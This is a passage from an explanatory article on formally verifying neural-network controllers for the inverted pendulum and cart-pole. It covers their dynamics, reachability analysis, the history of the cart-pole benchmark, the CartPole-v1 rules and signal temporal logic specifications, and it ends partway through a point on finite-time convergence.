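# Verifying neural-network controllers on the inverted pendulum and cart-pole: specifications for stabilisation and bounded state

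## What are the inverted pendulum and the cart-pole, and what does it mean to verify their controller?

An inverted pendulum has its weight above its pivot, so it falls over unless something keeps correcting it. In the simplest version, a motor at the pivot turns the rod to keep it upright. In the cart-pole, the pole swings freely on a hinge on top of a cart and can be kept up only by driving the cart back and forth along a track, much as a person balances a broomstick on an open palm. Engineers use both systems to teach control and to test new control methods, including neural networks that learn to balance them. Verifying such a network means proving mathematically that it does its job from every starting position in a stated range, or finding a starting position from which it fails.

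### The pendulum with a motor at its pivot

Take a ball of mass m at the end of a massless rod of length L. The angle θ measures how far the rod leans from the upward vertical, so θ = 0 means upright. A dot marks a rate of change: θ̇ is the angular velocity and θ̈ the angular acceleration. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the latest report of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, give the equation of motion as

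θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ̇)/(mL²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T the torque from the motor and c the friction at the pivot. The first term is gravity's contribution. Near the upright position sin θ has the same sign as θ, so a lean to the right produces an acceleration to the right, which makes the lean worse. (For an ordinary hanging pendulum, with the angle measured from its resting position, that term carries a minus sign and gravity pulls the weight back.) The second term is the motor's torque less friction, divided by mL², the ball's resistance to being turned about the pivot.

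When the rod is exactly vertical, at rest and without torque, every term is zero and the rod stays where it is, so the upright position is an equilibrium. It is unstable because even a slight lean grows, at first exponentially.

The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, θ and θ̇. If we know both at one instant, and the torque from then on, we can calculate all later motion from the equation. The angle alone is not enough, because a rod at five degrees on its way up will move differently from one at five degrees on its way down. The system under control is called the plant. In verification, "plant" means the equations of motion, so a proof covers a physical pendulum only as far as those equations describe it.

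### The cart-pole

The cart-pole has four state variables: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. Its single input is usually a horizontal force on the cart, and no motor acts at the hinge.

Lundberg and Roberge (2003), in *Classical Dual-Inverted-Pendulum Control*, split the pole's angular acceleration into two parts. Gravity contributes (g/l) sin θ, where l is the length of the pole, and a cart accelerating at ẍ contributes −(ẍ/l) cos θ. To hold the pole at a constant lean θ, the two must sum to zero, so the cart has to accelerate towards the lean at g tan θ. At three degrees that is about half a metre per second squared, so a cart starting from rest covers about a quarter of a metre in the first second and is still speeding up.

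A controller can hold the pole steady while the cart runs off the end of the track. Lundberg and Roberge therefore insist on measuring the cart's position as well as the pole's angle. They add an offset to the measured angle, proportional to the cart's distance from the centre of the track. The controller then keeps the pole leaning slightly towards the centre, and the cart moves back as it follows the lean.

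The cart-pole is hard to control because one force must both balance the pole and centre the cart. *Cart-pole system* (2010), a handout from the University of California, Santa Barbara, derives the equations near the upright position. There, a force F adds F/M to the cart's acceleration and F/(ML) to the pole's angular acceleration, where M is the cart's mass and L is the pole's length. The ratio of these two effects is the same for any force. If the cart is right of centre and the pole is leaning right, catching the pole takes a push to the right, even though centring the cart takes a push to the left.

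Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, defines a system as fully actuated in a given state if every acceleration can be produced by some input, and as underactuated otherwise. The pendulum with a motor at its pivot has one angle and one torque, so it is fully actuated as long as the motor is strong enough. The cart-pole is underactuated because it has two accelerations and only one force, which cannot set both independently.

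An underactuated system can still be controllable. In his earlier course notes, *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole* (2009), Tedrake shows that the cart-pole's linearised equations, the simplified version that holds near the upright position, allow a return to rest in finite time from any state, provided the force is unlimited. Underactuation restricts how the system can move at each instant, which affects the route it takes. Tedrake remarks that the state often has to move violently away from its target to reach it. The same thing happens when balancing a ruler on the hand. As Lundberg and Roberge point out, to carry the ruler to the left, the hand must first move sharply to the right, so that the ruler tips left and the hand can follow it. A limit on the cart's position therefore has to leave room for such detours, and a controller that eventually brings the cart exactly to the centre may still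 break the limit on the way.

### A neural network as the controller

A controller is a rule that turns the current state into an input for the plant. For the pendulum, it is a function that takes θ and θ̇ and returns a torque. The simplest such function is a weighted sum of θ and θ̇, which works near the upright position if the weights are well chosen. A neural network is a more flexible function that also maps θ and θ̇ to a torque.

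The networks are feed-forward, so numbers pass through them in one direction, layer by layer. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The two common choices are ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. A tanh unit at the output also caps the command, which is useful when the motor has a maximum force. The network has no memory, so the same state always yields the same output.

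The pendulum controller in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) has two hidden layers of 25 units each. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 751 weights and constants. None of the networks in Sasaki and colleagues' competition has more than a thousand units or more than five hidden layers, so these networks are tiny by the standards of present-day AI.

A ReLU network also has a structure that verification tools can use. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its total through unchanged. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, so the controller follows one linear rule in each region of the state space. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that proving things about a network's outputs is still not easy, even though the network consists of simple arithmetic.

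The weights come from training, commonly by reinforcement learning or behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the network on a simulated plant, scores the result (say, by how long the pole stays up) and adjusts the weights to raise the score. The cart-pole controllers in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) were trained this way, and they can apply only a force of +1 or −1. In behaviour cloning, engineers record what an existing controller does in many states and fit the network to reproduce it. Sasaki and colleagues' pendulum controllers were trained this way. The existing controller can be a predictive controller, which uses the plant's equations to plan ahead at every step and is often too slow to run on the machine itself.

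Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* that neither reinforcement learning nor cloning comes with a guarantee. Reinforcement learning raises a score on the states that came up during training, while cloning makes the average error small on the states in the recording. A network can do very well by either measure and still behave badly in a small region that training hardly covered.

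### One turn of the loop

The plant and the controller form a closed loop, in which the state determines the input and the input changes the state. A digital computer cannot evaluate the network at every instant. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) includes this limitation in its problem statement. Usually the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and keeps its output constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold.

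Sasaki and colleagues' pendulum problem illustrates the cycle. It sets m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, which makes the equation of motion θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T, and the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds. Suppose the rod starts at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians, about six degrees. The controller reads the state (0.1, 0), and the network outputs a torque of, say, −0.1. Gravity then contributes an acceleration of about +0.2 and the motor −0.8, for a total of −0.6. The motor holds that torque for 0.05 seconds, after which the rod is moving back towards the vertical at 0.03 radians per second and its lean is down to 0.0993. The controller reads the new state, the network computes a new torque, and the cycle repeats, 20 times a second.

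The controller gets no new reading within an interval, so if someone nudged the rod a hundredth of a second after a reading, the motor would keep applying the same torque until the next one. In the notation of *ReachNN* (2019), the plant follows ẋ = f(x, u(iδ)) throughout the i-th interval of length δ, where x now stands for the whole state and u(iδ) for the input computed at the start of the interval. Some analyses drop the hold and treat the network as responding continuously. immrax, one of the tools in the competition, supports only this continuous version. The two versions are different closed loops, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

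### Simulating many starts and proving something about all of them

A simulation runs this cycle forward from one starting state. The range of starting states that matters, the initial set, is usually a box with infinitely many states in it, so simulations can only sample it. For the cart-pole the box has four dimensions. Trying ten values of each variable takes 10,000 runs, and trying a hundred takes 100 million, which still leaves gaps between the grid points. Neighbouring starting states mostly lead to similar behaviour, but a controller that can only push left or right may push left from one state and right from the state next to it.

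Testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note in *OVERT*. A failure seen in simulation may not be a real one, because a simulator works with rounded numbers and finite time steps. When a simulated run breaks the specification, the competition tool CORA therefore recomputes the run with rigorous error bounds before reporting a violation.

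A proof must show that the closed loop satisfies a given property up to a time t, called the horizon, from every state in the initial set. Two kinds of property matter for these systems. A bounded-state property requires the position, angle or other variables to stay within fixed limits throughout the horizon. A stabilisation property requires the state to reach a small region around the upright equilibrium and stay there. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety similarly, requiring every trajectory from the initial set to reach a goal set at some step and never touch an unsafe set.

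Most such proofs rely on the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, starting from anywhere in the initial set. This set moves, stretches and bends over time. If it contains no forbidden states at time t, the system is within its limits at that time from every initial state. If it lies entirely inside the target region, the system has reached the target from every initial state.

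Tools generally can't compute the cloud exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set of manageable shape that is guaranteed to contain it. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes this as a loop that mirrors sample-and-hold. The tool takes the current set of states and bounds every output the network could produce from it. It then propagates the states and outputs together through the plant's equations for one control interval. The resulting enclosing set is the starting set for the next interval.

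The bounding replaces each awkward function with simple ones above and below it. For example, for leans between 0 and 0.2 radians, sin θ lies between 0.99θ and θ, so a tool can drop the sine and allow any value in that range. The resulting model includes every motion the pendulum can make, along with some that it cannot. Sidrane and colleagues build such bounds from several straight pieces, then shift them outwards slightly so that computer rounding errors cannot invalidate the guarantee.

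That guarantee is called soundness. A sound method never reports "verified" when the property is false of the model. If the enlarged set stays within the limits, so does the true set inside it. This argument fails when the plant's equations are only a good fit to data, with errors in both directions, because the true set may then extend outside the enlarged one. Sidrane and colleagues rule out drawing conclusions about the original plant from such an approximation.

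A tool can return three verdicts. "Verified" means the property holds for every start in the initial set. "Falsified" means the tool has found at least one starting state from which the closed loop breaks the property. "Unknown" means the tool has neither proved the property nor found such a state.

Suppose the limit on the cart's position is 0.5 metres, the cart never goes beyond 0.46, and the tool's over-approximation extends to 0.53. The tool cannot prove that the cart stays within the limit, and a search for a real trajectory that crosses it will also fail because none exists. Sidrane and colleagues call a violation that exists only in the enlarged model a spurious counterexample. Sasaki and colleagues describe a similar case for a controller that docks a spacecraft, where the simulated runs look stable but the reachable set that CORA computes grows explosively over time.

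More computation can sometimes resolve an "unknown" verdict. Akinwande and colleagues use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into pieces, for example by dividing the initial set into smaller boxes, and computes new bounds for each piece. Bounds over a small box are usually tighter, so the 0.53 might fall to 0.48 and the proof succeed. The property is verified once it has been proved for every piece, and falsified as soon as one piece yields a real counterexample. But the number of pieces can grow too large for any computer to handle, and then the verdict remains "unknown". A controller with a real fault can also get this verdict if the fault appears only from a few starting states that no simulation has tried.

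## Why did the cart-pole become a standard test for learned controllers?

The cart-pole came to verification from machine learning, where researchers have tested learning programs on it since the 1960s. Many chose it so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Over the years, researchers settled on fixed limits of ±12° for the pole and ±2.4 metres for the cart, and a program only had to keep both within these limits to succeed.

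### From BOXES to the failure signal

The earliest learned controllers were copies of existing ones. *The Pole Balancing Problem* (Brownlee, 2005), a review of the task, describes work from 1964 in which Widrow and Smith designed a linear controller by conventional methods and trained a single artificial neuron to reproduce it. This method, behaviour cloning, required a controller that already worked.

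BOXES, a program Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published in 1968, had no controller to copy and no equations of motion. It divided the range of each state variable into a few intervals, so that every state fell into one box. Each box held one instruction, to push left or right with a fixed force. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used a similar division, with 162 boxes, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*.

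Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, explain how BOXES improved its initially random instructions. Whenever the state entered a box, the program applied that box's push and started a clock. The run ended when the pole or the cart passed its limit, and each clock then showed how long the system had survived since entering that box. After the first run, the program reversed the instruction in every box the state had entered. After the second, it kept whichever instruction had led to longer survival. Over many runs, this favoured pushes that postponed failure. According to Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps after 600 runs.

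BOXES learned only when it failed. Politis and Licata point out that failures become rarer as control improves, so learning slows down as it begins to work.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, took over the task and found a way to learn between failures. Politis and Licata, who also found an error in the group's simulation program, give the reason for the choice: BOXES had already solved the problem, so any improvement would be easy to demonstrate. The new learner received no information about its performance except a failure signal. Anderson, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, writes the signal as

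r = −1 if |θ| > 12° or |x| > 2.4 m, and r = 0 otherwise.

A single −1 after thousands of pushes does not reveal which push was to blame. Barto, Sutton and Anderson therefore split the learner into two parts. One part chose the pushes, and the other, the critic, learned to predict failure. The critic's prediction p is near zero when failure is remote and becomes more negative as failure approaches. From it the learner computes a second signal at every step:

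r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t − 1)

where γ is a constant, usually a little below 1, that makes distant failures count for less. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a push takes the pole from a state with p = −0.2 to one with p = −0.6. Nothing has failed yet, so r is zero, but r̂ is −0.57 + 0.2 = −0.37, and the learner becomes less likely to push that way in that state again. The critic uses the same number to correct its own prediction. Rosen and colleagues record that this system balanced the pole for over 60,000 steps before it had completed 100 runs.

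The failure signal also defined success. Anderson accepts any trajectory that stays out of the forbidden regions, whether or not it holds the pole upright. Selfridge and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a penalty, one tenth of the penalty for failure, whenever the pole was within 1° of vertical. The learner cut its share of time there from 22% to 8%. Larger penalties reduced the share further, but the learner dropped the pole more often.

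Selfridge and colleagues also suggested giving a robot a ranked set of purposes. The robot should first avoid failure, then reduce the pole's average lean, then reduce the pole's angular velocity so that it stands still. Avoiding failure is a bounded-state property, while the other two purposes lead towards stabilisation, which the 1983 task left out.

Other researchers then adopted the task to compare their results with the earlier ones. Rosen and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing it. They likened their learner to a juggler, who succeeds as long as the balls stay in the air, however high or low the throws. Whitley, who trained networks with a genetic algorithm, chose the inverted pendulum because researchers had already tried many approaches on it. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, moved the 1983 learner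 from simulation to a physical pendulum, where its performance improved as it learned. By 2005 Brownlee counted the 1983 version among the de facto standards, but he complained that researchers still varied the details, which made their results hard to compare.

### The rules of CartPole-v1

Shared software settled most of those details. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a library of simulated tasks with a common interface, so that one learning program could run on all of them. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe how Gym became the de facto standard and present Gymnasium as its maintained successor. Both libraries include a cart-pole task, CartPole-v1, and Gym's *Cart Pole* traces it to the 1983 paper. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the current documentation, gives these rules:

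- Each of the four state variables starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. For the angle, in radians, that is about 3° either way.
- At every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It cannot choose to do nothing.
- The run terminates if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre.
- Otherwise the run stops after 500 steps, which is ten seconds at the customary 0.02 seconds per step.
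- Every step earns a reward of 1, including the step on which the run terminates.

The documentation also lists ranges of ±4.8 for position and ±24° for angle. These are the values a controller can receive as input, and they are twice the limits at which a run ends, so a specification should not use them. An optional setting replaces the reward with the older signal, which is −1 on failure and 0 at every other step.

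Apart from the time limit, this is still the 1983 task. A run earns the full 500 exactly when the state stays within the limits for the first 499 steps, because a failure on the 500th step costs nothing. A perfect score from every permitted start is therefore equivalent to a bounded-state property:

for every starting state in [−0.05, 0.05]⁴ and every step k from 1 to 499, |xₖ| ≤ 2.4 and |θₖ| ≤ 12°.

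The benchmark's pass criterion is weaker than this property. The threshold is 475 out of 500, and users of Gym commonly average the score over 100 consecutive runs. A controller that completes 95 runs and drops the pole after ten steps in the other five averages 475.5, so it passes even though it violates the property by failing from some permitted starts.

The rules also do not require the state to converge to upright. A pole that rocks between −11° and 11° for ten seconds scores the same as one that stands still. A cart that rolls away from the centre at a steady 0.2 metres per second also receives the full score, although it is two metres out when the run stops and would cross the limit two seconds later.

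Training may discourage such drifting even though the score does not. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which happens when time runs out. No reward follows termination, but after truncation a learning algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed. That estimate would be lower for a cart heading for the end of the track than for one at rest. This affects which controller training produces, but the property still covers only the ten seconds.

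### What makes it useful for verification

The plant has four state variables and its equations fit on two lines. In the usual frictionless form, which Brownlee sets out, they are

θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ (F + m l θ̇² sin θ)/(M + m)] / [l (4/3 − m cos² θ/(M + m))]

ẍ = [F + m l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)]/(M + m)

where F is the force, M the cart's mass, m the pole's mass and l half the pole's length. The customary values are a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole one metre long, and a force of 10 newtons either way. A verification tool can work directly from these formulas, with no need to estimate the plant from data.

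The cart-pole is highly unstable. With these values and no force on the cart, a pole that starts at rest with a lean of 0.05 radians passes 12° in just over half a second. A steady push in one direction tips an upright pole past the same limit in about a sixth of a second. When Anderson let a program choose its pushes at random, runs lasted about 12 steps on average. Over a ten-second horizon, a controller therefore has many chances to fail and can't pass by doing nothing. Anderson notes that people use pole balancing as an example of other unstable systems, such as two-legged walking and the aiming of a rocket thruster.

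Balancing the pole competes with keeping the cart on the track, especially when the track is short, so a proof has to cover the limits on both the pole's angle and the cart's position. Selfridge and colleagues found that their learner failed about 67 times before mastering the usual 4.8-metre track and more than 250 times before mastering a 2-metre one. When they shortened the track in stages and trained the learner at each length, it mastered the 2-metre track after a total of 82 failures.

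Classical control also supplies a simple controller for comparison. Brownlee gives it as

F = Fₘ sgn(k₁x + k₂ẋ + k₃θ + k₄θ̇)

where Fₘ is the fixed size of the push and sgn is the sign of the total, so the cart goes right when the weighted sum is positive and left when it is negative. This rule works near the centre of the track and fails when the cart starts far enough away. Engineers can use it to interpret a trained network. Anderson plotted his network's choices and found a narrow boundary between left and right pushes, much like that of the fastest possible left-or-right controller for the linearised cart-pole. The boundary shifted with the cart's position, so that the network leaned the pole towards the centre of the track, as Lundberg and Roberge's controller does by design.

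### Is the task too easy?

A benchmark for learning methods should separate good methods from poor ones, and there is strong evidence that the cart-pole no longer does. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights of 10,000 small networks at random and, without training them, scored each one from 20 random starts. They used CartPole-v0, the older version, which stops after 200 steps and counts an average score of 195 as solved. Over 3% of the simplest networks solved it, so random guessing would take only about 33 attempts on average. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms.

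Those simplest networks had no hidden layers and eight weights, four for each of the two pushes. The network applies the push with the larger output, so only the differences between the two sets of weights matter, and these four differences are the coefficients of the classical rule. Brownlee, drawing on a review of the task by Geva and Sitte, had already noted that a random search easily finds coefficients that work.

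The 3% figure applies to four seconds (200 steps) of balancing from starts close to upright. The share may be lower for CartPole-v1, which runs for 500 steps, because a cart that drifts slowly can still be on the track at 200 steps and leave it before 500. The same guessing did poorly on Gym's pendulum task, in which the rod can start at any angle and the controller loses points whenever the rod is away from upright. Oller and colleagues' best random network averaged −635 on that task, which counts as solved at −140.

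The task was harder for the early learners because the information they learned from required them to predict failure. Anderson observed that a linear rule is enough to choose the pushes, but predicting failure takes a nonlinear function. His one-layer learner ended up at about 16 steps per run, barely better than random pushing. His two-layer learner reached an average of 120,000 steps after about 8,000 failures. Random guessing avoids the prediction problem because it tries whole controllers and keeps the ones that score well.

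Researchers responded with harder versions. Brownlee lists tasks in which the controller isn't given the two velocities, the cart carries two poles of different lengths, or a second pole is hinged to the top of the first. He also reports that Geva and Sitte suggested time until failure is a poor measure of quality, and that time to stabilise, the amount of oscillation and the distances from centre and from vertical may reveal more. Such measures would distinguish between controllers that all score 500, and they again take account of convergence, which the CartPole rules leave out.

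The objection matters less for verification. It shows that good controllers are common and that a search will soon find one, but not that the controller works from every permitted start. Oller and colleagues found that many networks with middling average scores balanced the pole from some starts and dropped it from others. The networks with the highest averages were consistent, but each was tested over only 20 runs. A controller that fails from one start in a hundred still has a 37% chance of completing 100 random runs without a failure.

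Verifying even the four-coefficient rule takes work. The tool has to track the whole box of starting states through 499 successive choices between left and right, and account for both pushes whenever the boundary between them cuts through the current set of states. The cart-pole benchmark in the ARCH-COMP competition uses a neural network instead, and the competition's reports from 2024 to 2026 record no proof that covers the full set of starting states.

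## How is "bring the pole upright and keep the state within bounds" written as a formal specification?

"Bring the pole upright and keep the state within bounds" does not specify the starting states, the deadline, the state limits or how close to vertical counts as upright, and a verification tool needs numbers for all of them. These choices can determine the result regardless of the network being verified. No controller can satisfy one published cart-pole specification, read literally, while a published pendulum specification accepts a controller that holds the rod at a steady lean of 50°.

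### The parts of a specification

A specification for these systems has seven parts. The plant and the controller define the closed loop. The initial set and the horizon define the starting states and the length of time that the claim covers. The bounds, the target and the tolerance define what the closed loop must do.

The plant needs exact equations with a value for every constant. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, proposed two cart-pole problems to the ARCH workshop, which also hosts the competition. For the first they used a linearised plant:

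ẍ = 0.0043θ̇ − 2.75θ + 1.94u − 10.95ẋ

θ̈ = 28.58θ − 0.044θ̇ − 4.44u + 24.92ẋ

where u is the controller's output. These equations rely on the small-angle approximation, which replaces sin θ with θ. The specification nevertheless lets the pole lean as far as 0.5236 radians, or 30°, where sin θ is only 0.5, so the approximation overstates the pull of gravity there by about 5%. Anyone who wants a conclusion about a nonlinear pole has to account for the difference separately.

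Even one constant can be ambiguous. For the competition's cart-pole, Sasaki and colleagues give the pole's moment of inertia as three quarters of its mass times its length squared. With their mass and length, that comes to 0.0101 kg m², but their parameter list gives 0.0105. A tool has to use one of these values, and its proof then holds for that value.

The controller part of the specification must define both the network's weights and how its output becomes a force. In the second 2019 problem, the cart gets a push of +10 newtons if the first of the network's two outputs is larger and −10 newtons if the second is larger. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no rule for a tie. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule for similar networks. Ties are rare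 in simulation, but they make up the whole boundary between left and right pushes, so a tool that follows a set of states across that boundary needs a rule for ties.

The box of starting states can fix some variables at a single value. The linear problem sets both velocities to zero at the start, so a proof for that box would not cover a pole that is already swinging when the controller takes over. The second problem lets all four variables start anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, which is also the default range in Gymnasium's cart-pole. The Farama Foundation documents an option to widen that range, for instance to ±0.1.

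The bounds apply from the start, but the target applies only after the controller has had time to act. The tolerance turns the target from a single state into a small region. That region should limit every variable that has to settle, because a target for the angle alone lets the cart keep moving. In the linear plant above, for example, u = 5.61ẋ keeps an exactly vertical pole vertical while the cart loses only about 6% of its speed each second.

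### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers commonly write the timing requirements in signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. A formula in this logic is true or false of a single signal, a record of how some quantities change over time. For the cart-pole, the signal is one trajectory of the closed loop. The simplest formulas are comparisons such as θ ≤ 0.2, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Two operators add time:

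- G[a,b] φ ("always") holds at time t if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") holds at time t if φ holds at one or more times from t + a to t + b.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. G φ means the same as "not F not φ". If φ limits the pole's angle, then G φ is false when the pole leans too far at even a single moment.

Each interval is measured from the moment at which its formula is evaluated, which matters when operators are nested. F[0,8] G[0,2] φ means that φ holds continuously for two seconds, starting at some moment in the first eight seconds. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* uses this pattern in what it calls a stabilisation property of a circuit. The property requires a signal x to stay between −6 and 6 at all times. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within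 600 time units and stay below 1 for at least 300.

The cart-pole requirement has the same shape, with the start of the run in place of the trigger. Let x̄ and θ̄ be the limits on position and angle, T the horizon and Ts the time allowed for settling. The combined property is

G[0,T](|x| ≤ x̄ and |θ| ≤ θ̄) and F[0,Ts] G[0,T−Ts](state within tolerance)

where "state within tolerance" stands for four comparisons, one each for x, ẋ, θ and θ̇. The first half is the bounded-state property and the second half is the stabilisation property. The inner interval has length T − Ts so that the formula never refers to anything after the horizon. Even if the pole settles at the last permitted moment, Ts, the required calm stretch ends at T.

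The formula describes one trajectory, and Maler and Ničković developed their methods to check simulated runs one at a time. Verification requires the formula to hold for the trajectory from every starting state in the initial set.

The second half is weaker than it looks. Take T = 10 and Ts = 8, and suppose the pole is within tolerance from 3 to 5 seconds and then starts to sway, without ever reaching the limits x̄ and θ̄. The formula is true of this trajectory, because a calm stretch of two seconds began before the eighth second. An engineer who wants the pole to be still at the end of the run needs a different second half:

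G[Ts,T](state within tolerance)

Any trajectory that satisfies this version also satisfies the earlier one, because the calm stretch can begin at Ts. The converse is false, because the swaying pole satisfies only the earlier version.

### A fixed deadline or a settling time for each trajectory

The stronger version sets one deadline for all trajectories, but stabilisation can also be specified with a separate settling time for each trajectory. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) define several properties this way in *Fossil 2.0*, a tool that searches for proofs about such systems, using an unsafe set, a goal set and a final set that contains the goal set. For the cart-pole, the unsafe set would contain every state beyond x̄ or θ̄, and the final set would be the tolerance region.

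The "reach while avoid" property in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) requires every trajectory to reach the goal set at some finite time T without entering the unsafe set before then. It does not constrain the trajectory after T, so the pole may pass through upright and then fall. The "reach, avoid and remain" property adds that the trajectory never leaves the final set from T onwards. The "reach and stay while avoid" property lies between the two. It does not name the goal set and only requires that a suitable one exists. The paper notes that a trajectory may then enter and leave the final set several times before it stays for good.

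The goal set has to be smaller than the final set because a tolerance box generally contains states that will leave it whatever the controller does. Suppose the tolerance is ±0.001 for both the angle and the angular velocity, and the pole is at θ = 0.001 with θ̇ = 0.001. The pole is within tolerance but moving outwards, and no finite force can stop it instantly, so it leaves the box a moment later. If the state starts in a small enough goal set around the equilibrium, a good controller can keep it inside the box from then on.

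The two kinds of specification differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". Individual settling times allow each start its own T, which may be large for some starts, whereas a deadline is a single T that must cover the slowest trajectory. A common deadline often exists anyway. Suppose that no trajectory leaves the goal set once inside, that every trajectory reaches its interior in finite time, and that nearby starts lead to nearby trajectories. Each start then has a small neighbourhood from which all trajectories are in the goal set by the same time. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover a closed box, so the longest of their times works for all starts in the box. This argument does not show how long the deadline is, and it fails for a controller that jumps between two forces, because nearby starts can then lead to very different trajectories.

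The deadline suits tools that propagate whole sets of states. To check G[8,10](state within tolerance), such a tool only has to test whether the reachable set lies inside the tolerance region at each moment from 8 to 10 seconds. The exact reachable set passes this test if and only if every trajectory satisfies the formula.

This match does not hold for formulas that use "eventually". Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, examine an earlier method that translates a formula into tests of whether the entire reachable set satisfies a condition at a given time. Suppose that half of the trajectories are within tolerance only from 3 to 5 seconds and the other half only from 6 to 8 seconds. Every trajectory satisfies F[0,8] G[0,2](state within tolerance), but the whole reachable set is never within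 tolerance at once. The method therefore fails to verify a true property, because the reachable set at a given time does not record which trajectories have already stayed within tolerance for 2 seconds.

Kochdumper and Bak address this by tracking which initial state each reachable state came from. Their tool can then compute which part of the initial set satisfies a condition at each time, and combine those parts. They built it for linear plants without a neural network and note that the idea carries over to nonlinear plants. A fixed deadline makes this tracking unnecessary, and both competition problems below use fixed time windows.

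### Four specifications from the ARCH workshop

The competition's cart-pole problem first appeared in 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) uses the same initial set and formula for it as Sasaki and colleagues (2026). The single-pendulum problem is also the same in both years. The table compares these two problems with the 2019 proposals. Angles are in radians unless marked otherwise.

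| Problem | Initial set | Bounds throughout | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pendulum on a cart (2019) | x within ±0.5, θ within ±0.2, both velocities 0 | x within ±0.7, ẋ within ±1.0, θ within ±0.5236 | θ = 0, and stay there | 12 s |
| Nonlinear cart-pole, forces of ±10 N (2019) | x, ẋ, θ and θ̇ within ±0.05 | θ within ±15° | θ = 0, and stay there | 12 s |
| Single pendulum (competition) | θ in [1, 1.175], θ̇ in [0, 0.2] | none | θ in [0, 1] | every t in [0.5, 1] s |
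| Cart-pole (competition) | x and θ within ±0.1, ẋ and θ̇ within ±0.05 | none in the formula | x, θ and θ̇ within ±0.001 | every t in [8, 10] s |

The nonlinear cart-pole from 2019 has the same plant as Gym's CartPole but a different specification. The pole may lean up to 15°, whereas Gym stops a run at 12°. The run is also two seconds longer, and the cart's position has no limit.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote the two 2019 specifications in words, and the role of the 12 seconds is open to interpretation. It could be a deadline, so that the pole must be upright by 12 seconds and stay upright indefinitely. It could also be the horizon, so that the pole must become upright at some point in the run and stay upright until 12 seconds. Under the second reading, a pole that first reaches vertical at exactly 12 seconds succeeds, because the run ends then. The competition's formula for the cart-pole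 avoids this ambiguity by specifying when the time window starts and ends.

### Why the target needs a tolerance

Both 2019 proposals set the target as θ = 0. Most controllers that act continuously on the state cannot reach this target exactly. Bhat and Bernstein note in *Finite-Time Stability of Homogeneous Systems* that most design methods produce a closed loop with Lipschitz continuous equations, meaning that a change in the state changes the rates of motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Such a closed loop converges exponentially at best. For example, if the lean shrinks as 0.2e⁻ᵗ radians, with t in seconds, it is about a millionth of a radian after 12 seconds but never becomes zero.

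A trajectory that does not start at the upright equilibrium can approach it but not reach it in finite time, because Lipschitz continuous equations have exactly one solution through any given state, both forwards and backwards in time. Suppose a pole that started with a lean reached the equilibrium at 12 seconds. A pole that had been at rest there all along would be in the same state, so that state would have two possible pasts, and the equations allow only one.

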